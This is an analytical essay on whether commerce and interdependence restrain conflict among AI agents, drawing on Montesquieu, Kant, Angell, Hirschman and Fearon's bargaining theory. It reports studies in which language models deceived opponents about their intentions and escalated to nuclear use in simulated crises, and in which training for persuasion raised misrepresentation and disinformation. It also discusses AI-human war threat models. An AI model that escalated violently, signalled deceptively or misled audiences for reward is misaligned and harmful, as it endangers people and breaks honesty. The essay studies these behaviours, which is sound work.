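# Trade and Interdependence as Restraints on Conflict Among AI Agents

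## What is the claim that commerce keeps the peace?

The commercial peace is the thesis that trade makes war less likely, because partners who gain from dealing with each other lose those gains when they fight. The eighteenth-century version, known as *doux commerce* ("gentle commerce"), adds that buying and selling make people gentler. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have debated both claims since. The question has recently come up again for AI agents, which are AI systems that act over time to pursue goals, whether or not they do so on behalf of a human or firm. These agents have begun to trade, and if commerce restrains states, it might restrain them too.

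### Montesquieu, Kant and Angell

The usual starting point is Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), which makes two separate claims in *Book Twenty* (2024 translation). The first, in the opening chapter, is about manners. Montesquieu wrote that commerce cures destructive prejudices, and that it is almost a general rule that gentle morals and commerce go together. He reasoned that trade spread knowledge of how other nations live, and that people's morals became less ferocious as they compared those ways with their own. "Commerce" had a broader meaning then. Céline Spector notes in the *Dictionnaire Montesquieu* that dictionaries of the period defined it both as company and communication among people and as the exchange of goods. Some of the softening of morals may therefore have come from the company. Two AI agents that swap payments for computing time through a software interface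 would have commerce in the second sense and perhaps very little in the first.

In the next chapter, which is about interest, he wrote that "the natural effect of commerce is to incline to peace," because two nations that trade come to depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. This effect doesn't require the nations to like each other.

He then qualified this claim, saying that the spirit of commerce unites nations but does not unite individuals in the same way. In countries where people feel only that spirit, they put a price on every human action and moral virtue, even the small kindnesses that humanity asks for. Commerce gives people a sense of exact justice, which is opposed to banditry but also to the virtues that lead someone to give up his own interest for another's sake. He observed that hospitality is rare in commercial countries and common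 among bandit peoples. This matters for AI agents because an agent that acts only on its interests resembles a trader with this sense of exact justice more than a good neighbour. It would honour a bargain as long as it served its interests, and there would be no goodwill to rely on afterwards.

Kant (1795), in the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace*, kept the argument about interest and dropped the one about manners. He wrote that the "spirit of commerce" cannot coexist with war and sooner or later takes hold of every state. Because money is perhaps the most dependable of a state's powers, governments find that they must promote peace "without any moral urge". He added that this tendency is not certain enough to support predictions, but is enough to make working for peace a duty. He also remarked there that even a race of devils could organise a state, so long as they were intelligent.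 That remark, which is easy to apply to AI agents, concerns a people living under coercive laws, whereas Kant later introduces commerce as a help to states that have no effective law above them.

Neither writer settled whether gentle morals and commerce go together because commerce makes people gentle or because gentle people are able to trade. Edmund Burke held the second view. In one of Kant's footnotes, peace comes first. Once nature has compelled the peoples of the Siberian rivers to peace, they will bring wood to the Arctic coast and exchange it for animal products. The same doubt would apply to any group of AI agents that trade peacefully with each other, because something else may already be keeping them from attacking.

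Norman Angell (1910), in *The Great Illusion*, asked a narrower question, whether a modern state could profit from attacking another. He argued that wealth in an advanced economy rests on credit and commercial contract. If a conqueror confiscates property, he breaks those contracts and credit collapses, and because finance crosses borders, he loses wealth too. If he respects the property of the conquered to avoid this, it stays with the inhabitants and he gains nothing. By Angell's account, no individual German got a single mark's worth of Alsatian property when Germany annexed Alsace. Martin Ceadel of Oxford University, in 1914-1918-online's *Angell, Ralph Norman* (2015), gives the best-known version of the argument, in which an invading Germany that seized all the gold in the Bank of England would lose a thousand times more than it took.

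Angell pointed to bond prices as evidence. Belgian three per cent bonds stood at 96 and German ones at 82; Norwegian three-and-a-half per cents stood at 102 and Russian ones at 81. Investors evidently trusted the small states more, which counts against the belief that prosperity follows military power. The prices are weaker evidence that conquest cannot pay, since a small state may be a safe borrower because its large neighbours keep each other away from it. Ceadel finds a second, shakier argument in the book, that wealth belongs to individuals and not to territories, so new territory brings a country no benefit. It follows, as Angell later sometimes admitted, that a country also loses nothing by surrendering territory.

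The preface to the 1913 edition of Angell's book gives his thesis as "not that war is impossible, but that it is futile". Many people still remember him as the man who called war impossible just before 1914. In the World Peace Foundation's *The Great Illusion 114 Years On*, Alex de Waal describes this as a common misstatement. By the time of the 1913 edition, Winston Churchill and others had cited the First Balkan War as a refutation. Angell replied that the illusion concerned the benefits of war and not its likelihood, which depended on whether the parties were wise or foolish. He added that the Balkans were outside the mainstream of European economic life and had never developed the contacts that dampened hatreds elsewhere. When Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, he campaigned for eight days to keep Britain neutral, which suggests he thought a general war could happen.

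The defence is fair, since war among closely trading states in 1914 does not refute the claim that war fails to pay. But it is strong evidence against the belief that unprofitable wars will not be fought, and it leaves Angell's peace dependent on governments believing him. This part of the argument would change the most with AI agents on both sides. Agents that estimate their own losses well might need no persuading, so more would depend on whether Angell was right that war is unprofitable. Credit collapses when an army invades, but a rack of processors may work just as well for a new owner, so seizing it could be profitable.

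### Five mechanisms under one claim

The commercial peace covers at least five mechanisms, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

- Commerce changes character. This is the claim in Montesquieu's chapter on manners: people who deal with strangers come to want different things. It can only work on an agent whose goals or habits shift with experience.
- Interest checks passion. Here the desires stay as they were, but a steady love of gain holds down anger, pride and the appetite for glory. The economist Albert Hirschman later wrote the history of this idea. An agent without passions would have nothing for its interest to check.
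- War forfeits gains. A calculating party counts the trade it would lose as part of the price of fighting. Economists call a cost of this kind an opportunity cost. Reciprocal dependence belongs here, and so does the argument about the Bank of England.
- Trade lets rivals signal resolve. Rivals may fight because neither can tell how much the other is prepared to endure. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, list private information among the factors that can lead AI agents into conflict. A party that suspends a profitable trade pays a visible price, one that a bluffer would be less willing to pay, so its rival learns something without a battle.
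- Third parties defend the market. Outsiders who would lose by a war between two others have a reason to stop it. Kant expected states to mediate wherever war threatened, as if they stood in permanent alliance. The outsiders need enough strength to be heard.

These mechanisms do not always work together. A party that depends on trade too heavily to interrupt it for even a week cannot signal by interrupting it, however much it would lose in a war. Character could restrain even an agent with nothing to lose.

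### Comparative advantage, and what it leaves out

The idea of forfeited gains rests on comparative advantage, an economic concept that writers on AI often cite. A party has a comparative advantage in a good when it gives up less of other goods to make it than its partner would. This can be true even if the party isn't better than its partner at making anything. A short post, *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, gives an example with two parties and two goods, hamburgers and cat videos, and measures the energy needed to make each good in joules.

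| | One hamburger | One cat video | Hamburgers forgone per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10,000 J | 10,000 J | 1 |
| AI | 5 J | 20 J | 4 |

The AI is far better at making both videos and hamburgers. But with the energy it uses to make one video, it could make four hamburgers, while the person could make only one. So the person has the comparative advantage in videos and the AI has it in hamburgers, and both gain from trading at any rate between one and four hamburgers per video. If they trade one video for two hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules to make the video instead of 20,000 to make the hamburgers, and the AI uses 10 joules to make the hamburgers instead of 20 to make the video, so each uses half the energy it would have needed without the trade.

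The gains would be the same if a less efficient AI agent replaced the person in the upper row of the table. But they come from the difference between the table's last two figures, one and four, and two agents running copies of the same model on the same hardware could well have the same figure. They would then gain nothing by specialising, apart from whatever they saved by working at a larger scale.

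The theorem of comparative advantage compares two situations, one in which each party lives on what it can make alone and one in which they trade. Both assume that each party keeps what it owns. If one party can rob the other, trade may no longer be its best option. The AI could make 500 videos with the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one, so if it could safely take the person's energy supply, it would do far better than by trading for what the person makes with it. The post concludes that comparative advantage does not by itself protect a weaker party. The AI will want to trade if other guarantees already protect the person, but without those guarantees the prospect of trade adds no security.

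Critics of *doux commerce* have long pointed out that much of the trade its admirers thought gentle rested on slavery and colonial conquest, so the same European states bought from some peoples and robbed others. Angell compared trade with plunder, which the theorem does not do, and claimed that trade is more profitable. But his claim rests on facts about credit and property in the Europe of his day, and no general result in economics guarantees that it holds elsewhere.

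### Conflict and interdependence among AI agents

Hammond and colleagues reported that, as of early 2025, groups of advanced AI agents were still fairly rare, but some already traded million-dollar assets and others recommended actions to commanders in battle. They expected large numbers of agents to act as people's assistants and representatives. They also gave two reasons not to assume that better AI will by itself prevent conflict among agents. Agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still come into conflict if the users' interests diverge. And as agents become more capable, coordination failures among those with a shared goal should tend to decrease, but conflict between those with different goals may get worse.

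According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, some people have taken comparative advantage as a reason to trust powerful AIs, though the paper doesn't name them. Their hope is about trade between humans and AIs. It could be stronger or weaker for two AI agents, where neither need be in the other's power.

Judging the claim requires a definition of conflict. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly. In settings where the parties' aims are neither identical nor wholly opposed, they count as conflict any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no party could do better without another doing worse. A lawsuit is a conflict on that definition, and so is the overuse of a common fishery. The claim that commerce keeps the peace concerns a narrower kind of conflict, namely costly fighting, sabotage or seizure that leaves the parties with less in total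 than an available agreement would. A theft that wastes nothing and only moves goods from one owner to another is not a conflict under either definition, although it is what the victim fears. Trade might therefore secure peace without securing safety from robbery, or the reverse.

Two parties are interdependent when each would lose something hard to replace if exchange stopped. A large volume of trade is not enough. An agent that buys all its storage from one of a hundred identical sellers barely depends on that seller, because it could switch to another. Two agents that exchange only a single component a year may still be unable to do without each other. Montesquieu's buyer and seller both have an interest in the deal, but they are interdependent only if neither could easily replace what the other provides.

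Most of what a party would lose by fighting lies in the future, so it matters how much the party cares about the future. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff next period counts against the same payoff now. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 100 next year is worth 90 today, the same gain a year later is worth 81, and a trade that yields 100 every year forever, starting next year, is worth 900. With a factor of 0.5, the same trade is worth only 100, and an agent would give it up for any prize above that. Patience does not necessarily make agents peaceful, because seized resources also yield returns year after year. In the example of the hamburgers and the videos, a longer future makes the AI willing to attempt a seizure at worse odds.

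## Can commerce calm agents that already calculate?

The idea that interest can check passion began as a way to restrain dangerous rulers. In *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), Albert Hirschman traced it through European writers of the sixteenth to eighteenth centuries who had lost faith in moral instruction. Preachers and philosophers had long told princes to master their anger and their appetite for glory, but princes kept going to war out of both. Some writers then proposed using one passion to restrain another, and they settled on the love of gain, which they gave the milder name "interest".

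In Hirschman's account, interest had the advantage of being steady and predictable. A ruler's anger at an insult may last a week, but his wish to be richer persists. David Hume thought this wish acted on everyone, at all times and in all places. Neighbours could therefore guess what a ruler guided by interest would do next, and could make arrangements with him that they would never have risked with one who sought glory.

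Montesquieu and the Scottish economist Sir James Steuart both expected growing markets to restrain the arbitrary acts of sovereigns, at home and abroad, as Hirschman recalled in *Rival Interpretations of Market Society* (1982). Montesquieu's example was the bill of exchange, a written order to pay money in another place. In Book XXI of *The Spirit of the Laws*, he told how medieval kings extorted money from Jewish merchants, who then invented these bills to hide their wealth. Francesca Trivellato's *The Promise and Peril of Credit* (2019) treats this origin story as a legend, but Montesquieu's reasoning doesn't depend on it. Once merchants could send wealth abroad on paper, kings gained very little from sudden confiscations and had to govern more prudently. Montesquieu concluded that people are fortunate when it is in their interest not to be wicked, even though their passions tempt them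 to be.

In *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Oeconomy* (1767), Steuart compared the modern economy to a watch, so delicate that a rough hand stops it. A ruler who interferes violently therefore destroys the source of his own revenue. Steuart also observed that watches keep going wrong and need a skilled workman to set them right, so his comparison still allowed for frequent, gentler intervention.

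Neither example requires the ruler to become calmer. The king in Montesquieu's story could be as greedy and furious as before and still find the strongboxes empty. Steuart's ruler holds back because force would break the thing he wants. Both arguments would work on an agent that had never felt anger, provided its rivals' wealth was as easy to move as a bill of exchange or as easy to break as a watch. Some of an AI agent's wealth might meet that condition. An encrypted file of model weights (the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves) can leave the country in minutes, but a data centre can't be moved that quickly and is harder to break than a watch.

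### What changes when an agent has no passions

Suppose that peaceful trade is worth 100 to a ruler and that a war would bring him 60 on average, counting the chance that he loses. He may still start the war out of anger. A habit of calculating profit could stop him, and the writers Hirschman studied hoped commerce would prevent wars of this kind. A maximiser, an agent that always picks the option with the highest expected payoff, would never start that war, even if commerce had given it no such habit.

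Now suppose that war would bring 120 and peace 100. The maximiser attacks, and commerce can prevent this only by raising the value of peace above 120 or lowering the value of war below 100. Calming passions does not help, because the maximiser acts only on the payoffs. Even favourable payoffs may not be enough, because calculating parties sometimes fight when neither can trust the other to keep a bargain.

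Perfect calculation also removes some restraints. A human ruler who would gain 120 by attacking may hold back out of pity, shame or fear, which are also passions. The writers Hirschman studied worried mainly about the passions that start wars. An agent with no passions would avoid unprofitable wars but would not hesitate to start profitable ones.

A calculating agent can also want glory. It might be designed, or might have learned, to value being ahead of its rivals, and it could pursue that goal calmly. Trade would then restrain it only if it valued the gains from trade more than the rank it could win through conflict. If rank were the only thing it valued, a deal that enriched both sides equally would be worth nothing to it. Montesquieu's hope depended on rulers who wanted money as well as greatness, and a builder of AI agents can't assume that they will want both.

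### How advanced models behaved in simulated crises

Real AI agents may not maximise any simple payoff. Most are language models trained first on human writing and then on human or automated ratings. They could have picked up something like human passions, or at least the habit of writing as if they had them.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, all of which now have successors, play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in two-player games. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.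 The side that chose the more violent option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Occasionally, an accident replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell it was an accident.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action that an accident escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model took was a return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. When one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

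These rates are poor evidence of passion, even though they resemble the behaviour of hot-headed leaders. Payne finds the absence of concessions puzzling and suggests that training makes capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the scoring was zero-sum, so a concession gave points to the opponent and the two sides had nothing to trade. Under that scoring, an agent that coldly maximised its points might well have escalated too.

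GPT-5.2 gives better evidence, because it so often acted against its own analysis. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other two models. Its escalation in those games peaked at a median of 175 on a scale that ended at 1,000, and in its private notes it often correctly described how its opponents were exploiting its restraint. In games with a deadline, the median peak rose to 900 and it won six of eight. A deadline can change a calculating player's best move, since nobody can retaliate after the last turn, but that doesn't explain why the model kept losing the open-ended games while diagnosing the reason. Payne suggests that training on human ratings gave it a dislike of escalation that only enough pressure overcomes. He had no access to the training, and the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not isolate the effect of either the training or the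 deadlines.

Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros found similar differences in 2025 when they had earlier models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a game in which both players do well by cooperating but each can gain in a single round by cheating. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even with hostile players, which badly hurt their scores. That persistence would be hard to explain if every model had simply maximised its score.

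Some of the reasoning in the crisis games resembles the pride that the writers Hirschman studied feared. Claude accepted a high risk of escalation in one game because looking weak "would end my personal legacy". But Payne had described one leader as image-conscious and listed personal legacy among the other's main concerns, so the models may have been acting out a character. Whoever deploys an agent can give it a different character, and rewriting a few lines of instructions would probably calm agents like these faster than years of trade.

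Interest was supposed to make rulers predictable, but the models in these games were only partly predictable. On average, their actions matched their signals about 70 per cent of the time. Claude was reliable at low stakes, with an 84 per cent match, but in the middle of the scale it acted more violently than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. Near a deadline, Gemini cited its opponent GPT-5.2's record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 abandoned that restraint. A trading partner that judged an agent by its conduct in quiet times could make the same mistake.

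Payne also suggests that models may lack the fear that steadied Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If he is right, they are missing a passion that used to keep the peace, and commerce has no obvious way to supply it.

Earlier studies found aggressive tendencies in weaker models. According to Payne's summary, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Payne's tournament included no people for comparison, but its results suggest that the sensitivity to framing has persisted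 through several generations of models.

### Do markets form character?

Commerce might still restrain agents by changing their character. Hirschman divided the long debate about this into rival views that markets civilise people, corrupt them, or have little effect on them.

The fullest account of the civilising view that Hirschman could find came from Samuel Ricard, whose handbook of commerce first appeared in 1704. Ricard wrote that trade makes a proud man supple and serviceable. The merchant learns prudence and honesty because he needs them to succeed, and he avoids scandal for fear of damaging his credit. Ricard allowed that the merchant might only look decent, and Hirschman remarks that this may involve some hypocrisy. The improvement therefore depends on other people watching the merchant, remembering what he did and deciding whether to lend to him.

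On the corrupting view, markets use up virtues they cannot replace. Fred Hirsch argued in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) that a contractual economy needs truth, trust and restraint inherited from older religious and communal life, and that the pursuit of individual advantage wears these away. The third view holds that markets are too weak to remake a society, so aristocratic habits and institutions survive alongside them. Hirschman thought these views could be combined, since a market could wear down some virtues while it built up others.

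Evidence about people supports both of the stronger views. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2010) ran sharing and bargaining games in 15 small and varied populations. They measured market integration by the share of calories that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. Where people bought more of their food, players divided money more fairly with anonymous partners. Members of world religions also played more fairly, though not on every measure. This is a correlation, so Edmund Burke's objection that civilised people are the ones able to trade still applies. Posch and Raz (2025) come closer to answering it with data from the United States between 1850 and 1920, when growing market integration fostered cooperation with strangers and shifted it away from kin. Experiments that randomly assign people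 to markets are rarer, but Jha and Shayo (2019) gave Israelis stocks to trade and tracked their votes.

In *Morals and Markets*, Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) found the opposite effect in the laboratory. They let people choose between money and the life of a mouse. About 46 per cent of those who decided alone accepted 10 euros and let the mouse die. Among sellers, 72 per cent were willing to accept 10 euros or less when bargaining with a single buyer, and 76 per cent were willing to in a market with many buyers and sellers. The traders took part in repeated rounds while the others decided once, so repetition may explain part of the gap.

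The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Henrich's players were fair to the person they were dealing with, while Falk and Szech's traders harmed a third party who had no say in the deal. Commerce could make two AI agents treat each other fairly but leave them careless about harming anyone else.

Neither result carries over directly to AI agents, because people and models acquire their characters differently. A person who lives by trade picks up its norms from parents, neighbours and experience. A deployed language model may keep notes on past dealings, but its weights are usually fixed, so trading doesn't change the model itself. The feeble view is therefore the natural starting point for such an agent. Markets can shape its character only if developers train it on commercial results, or if customers keep choosing the models that earn more and the others disappear.

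### Models trained to win customers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tried the first of these routes. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities and chose between pairs of messages. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the models to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred and the reasoning behind it. The other, text feedback, also taught them to predict what the audience members had thought of each message. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for deception and other harms, and human evaluators validated its judgements.

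For each training run, the table shows the gain in win rate against the untrained model, in percentage points above 50%, and the share of messages that contained a given harm. The paper's abstract does not always pair gains and harms from the same run.

| Model and method | Task | Gain in win rate | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, text feedback | Sales | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
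| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Sales | 0.1 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Elections | 2.4 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Qwen, text feedback | Social media | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, text feedback | Social media | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm type, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while Llama's win rate improved. The largest proportional rise was in Qwen's disinformation, which increased by 189 per cent but still appeared in fewer than one post in twenty. Qwen's sales pitches also became more deceptive while winning hardly any more customers, which fits badly with the idea that deception is a trade-off for greater success. The gains appear real, at least for Llama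 in sales, since human readers preferred the trained model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

El and Zou interpret the pattern as a race to the bottom driven by market competition. But their simulated customers never received the product, so they could not discover that a pitch was false and take their business elsewhere, a check that Ricard thought essential. The training rewarded persuasion at first sight, and a merchant who faced only first-time customers might also learn to mislead them. A developer could instead reward an agent for repeat business with partners who check what they receive. That might teach the agent to be honest, or it might teach it to lie only where nobody checks.

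The results fit Hirsch's account better than Ricard's. Developers had made both models fairly honest, and a single pass of training for commercial success reduced that honesty in most cases. The effect was small, the models were small and the audience was artificial, but an operator who trains an agent on revenue has no particular reason to stop after one pass.

El and Zou's models had no means of taking anything by force, so their behavior does not show whether such training makes an agent more willing to fight. The training could still make peace harder to keep. Settling a dispute depends partly on rivals believing each other's offers, and an agent that has learned to mislead customers may also mislead a rival.

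## How would trade keep calculating agents from fighting?

An agent that expects more from war than from the present peace has a reason to attack, but also a reason to ask for better peace terms. Its rival would often be better off agreeing, because fighting destroys resources that a payment would only transfer. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) presents the standard model of this bargaining.

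Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, which could be a territory or a block of computing capacity. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and the fighting causes losses of cA for A and cB for B. War is therefore worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B on average. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B would rather let A have any share below p + cB than fight. The shares between those two points form the bargaining range, which has a width of cA + cB.

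Fearon illustrates this with two players who can either divide $100 or fight over it. Fighting costs each player $20 and each wins half the time, so a war is worth $30 to each, and both do better with any split that gives each at least $31. The result also holds for very unequal parties. If A would win 95 per cent of the time and fighting cost each side $5, A would accept no less than $90, so B could get at most $10.

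An attacker's expected gain can't explain a war by itself, because the other side could have offered the attacker a little more than the war was worth to it. Something must also have kept the two sides from finding a deal or from trusting it.

### Three reasons why bargaining fails

The first is private information. If both players in the $100 game are certain of winning, each expects $80 from fighting and no split can satisfy them both. But two rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each gets a better deal by seeming stronger or more willing to fight than it is, so neither has much reason to believe the other. In July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later, Russia warned Germany that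 it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at even. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed a mere claim and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it.

Commitment problems arise even when nobody hides anything. Fearon describes two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other will be dead and unable to retaliate. A similar problem leads to preventive attacks, in which a party strikes now because it expects to be weaker later.

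Fearon finds the third reason, an indivisible prize, less convincing. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over who should take the Spanish throne, which two princes could not easily share. But rivals can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, because a lottery with the same odds as the war would give both sides the same chances without the damage, but the loser might refuse to hand over the prize.

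### What lost trade adds

Suppose A and B also trade, and a war would cost them tA and tB in lost trade. The bargaining range now runs from p − cA − tA to p + cB + tB. If both sides know all these figures and keep their promises, widening the range prevents no wars, because the two sides would have settled anyway. Trade can make a difference only where one of the causes of war is present.

Private information is the easiest to work through. Let A make one demand, x, which B must accept or fight. A knows everything except B's cost of fighting, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and C. B compares its remaining share, plus its trade, with what it expects from war, and fights if

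cB < x − p − tB.

Call the right-hand side z. The chance of war is then z/C, and A's expected gain over fighting at once is

(z + cA + tA + tB) × (C − z)/C.

The first bracket is A's gain from an accepted demand compared with war, and the fraction is the chance that B accepts. A larger demand raises A's gain but lowers the chance that B accepts. The product is largest when z = (C − cA − tA − tB)/2, so the chance of war is (C − cA − tA − tB)/2C, or zero if that is negative.

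The table uses p = 0.5, C = 0.4 and cA = 0.1. The last two columns add each side's trade to its share of the prize.

| Trade that a war would destroy | A's demand | Chance of war | A's total in peace | B's total in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 0.05 for each side | 0.65 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 for B only | 0.70 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 for A only | 0.60 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

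Trade cuts the risk of war by a third here, because A would now lose a more valuable peace if B refused its demand, so A takes less of a chance on a refusal. The risk depends only on the trade's total value to both agents, and a total of 0.3 would remove it entirely. How the agents divide the prize also depends on which of them would lose the trade's benefits. When only B has something to lose, A raises its demand from 0.65 to 0.70 and so takes half of what the trade is worth to B. B still does better than it would without trade, but it gives up some of its share of the prize in return for the added safety.

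The prospect of losing trade can also keep peace between agents that would gain an advantage by striking first. Suppose A would win 70 per cent of the time if it struck first and 30 per cent of the time if B did. Fearon shows that no division is safe from a surprise attack when the gap between those chances, here 0.4, exceeds the two sides' combined losses from war. If those losses are 0.1 and 0.2, no division is safe. If war would also end trade worth more than 0.1 to the two sides together, some division would be safe again.

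### An error about opportunity costs

In the influential article *Investing in the Peace*, Gartzke, Li and Boehmer (2001) argued that the prospect of losing trade does not reduce the chance of war, because if A knows that B has trade to lose, A demands more. In their example, the two sides dispute $100, each has an even chance of winning, and fighting would cost A $20 and B anywhere from $0 to $40. A offers B $30, which half of all possible opponents would refuse. When peace also brings each side $10 from trade, A cuts its offer to $20, and the same half would refuse.

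Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found a mistake in the calculation. Gartzke and colleagues had A make the offer that an opponent with average costs would barely accept, rather than the offer that serves A best. Without trade, A earns $52.50 on average by offering $40 and $50 by offering $30, and only a quarter of opponents refuse the $40 offer. With trade, A earns $70 by offering $40 and $60 by offering $20, and nobody refuses the $40 offer. Once the mistake is corrected, trade lowers the chance of war in their example from 25 per cent to zero.

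The original intuition was half right, since A does exploit B's dependence, but only for half of what B's trade is worth.

### Trade can also invite disputes

The calculation so far assumes that a dispute has already begun and that A will make some demand. Morrow (1999), in *How Could Trade Affect Conflict?*, treats crises as contests of resolve in which each side can observe only part of the other's willingness to fight. If trade reduces that willingness on both sides, a party considering a dispute has more to lose but also faces a rival that is less likely to resist. These effects oppose each other, and Morrow concludes that we can't determine from theory alone which is stronger.

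In the worked example, one-sided dependence on trade can make war more likely if A is free to make no demand. Suppose that each side holds half the prize and that A loses 0.10 by raising a dispute, whatever B replies. Without trade, A's best demand would bring it 0.556 on average before that loss. This is only 0.056 more than its half, so A leaves B alone. If B alone has 0.10 of trade to lose, A's best demand brings 0.625. The gain is now 0.125, so A starts a dispute, and the chance of war rises from zero to 25 per cent. If each side has 0.05 of trade to lose, A's gain is only 0.075 and it makes no demand.

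So one-sided dependence may produce more disputes while making each one less dangerous. An AI agent could probably raise a dispute just by sending a message, whereas states must recall ambassadors or move troops, so Morrow's objection is more serious for AI agents.

Morrow, as summarised by Gartzke and colleagues, also pointed out that firms trade less where they expect conflict. There would then be little trade between the parties it is supposed to restrain.

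### Cutting ties to show resolve

Gartzke and colleagues' second argument doesn't depend on the mistaken one. In it, B can end the trade before A makes its demand. If war would do B little harm, B expects to fight unless it gets a good offer. Fighting would destroy the trade anyway, so B gives up little by ending it early. A B that would be badly hurt by war would rather keep the trade and accept a poor settlement. A therefore makes a better offer when B has ended the trade, which prevents some wars that B would have fought over a bad offer.

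One of their examples is the Agadir crisis of 1911, when France sent troops to the Moroccan city of Fez and Germany demanded compensation. After talks broke down, France and Britain withdrew funds from German banks. By September a financial crisis threatened the German currency, and in November Germany gave way. Another is the Suez crisis of 1956. The United States began selling pounds on 5 November and warned Britain that it would block access to the International Monetary Fund's reserves. Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

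A simpler explanation fits both cases at least as well as signalling does. Germany and Britain may have given way to stop the harm they were suffering, rather than because they had learned how determined their opponents were. Polachek and Xiang add that a party can't signal by giving up trade unless it values that trade, so the signalling account also relies on opportunity costs.

Two AI agents could close a payment channel and reopen it a second later. An agent would lose almost nothing in a break that short, so its rival would learn very little about its resolve. To show resolve, the agent would have to give up something it couldn't quickly get back, such as a large deposit or a tool that took months to build with its partner.

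### Would AI agents know more about each other?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a war between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree sharply about who would win. Scores on multiple-choice tests are a poor guide to the chance of victory, no such war has been fought before, and AI systems find strategies that their designers didn't foresee and can behave unpredictably in new surroundings. Humans and AIs may also analyse evidence differently and decide at very different speeds, and many people may doubt that an AI could be an opponent at all. Goldstein adds that a bluff could have a larger effect than usual under this much uncertainty.

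Some of these reasons disappear when both parties are AI agents. Neither is likely to dismiss the other as a mere tool, and if they run on similar models they should draw similar conclusions from the same evidence. But even two copies of one model could have different evidence, because they could differ in how much computing power they control, who would come to their aid and which weaknesses they have found in each other's systems. Untested weapons and unpredictable behaviour would also remain problems.

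An AI agent could let its rival read its code and weights, an option Japan lacked in 1904. The rival could still be unsure how the agent would act, because nobody can yet reliably predict a large model's behavior from its weights, and the agent's conduct also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. The rival would also need to know that the files it read are the ones in use. Disclosure would be dangerous too, because anyone who holds a model's weights can run a copy and search for inputs that make it fail, much as Russia could have used Japan's plan of attack.

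A neutral inspector might avoid that danger. It could examine both agents in a sealed system, report only whether a deal exists that both prefer to fighting, and then delete what it had seen. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, from the research organisation Forethought, similarly suggests that advanced AI could serve as a mutually trusted arbiter, though for questions such as which moral view is correct. In the worked example, an honest report of B's cost would remove the risk of war, but A would then demand everything up to B's limit, so an opponent with a high cost would rather keep it secret. However, refusing the inspection might itself suggest weakness, which could push many agents into accepting it.

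Concern for reputation could also make bluffing more tempting. Fearon notes that small nations sometimes fight wars they expect to lose, to seem hard to subdue. If thousands of copies of an agent bargain with different partners, all those partners can learn from one copy's concession what the others might accept. The agent's operator could decide that a reputation for toughness is worth the losses from fighting over something trivial.

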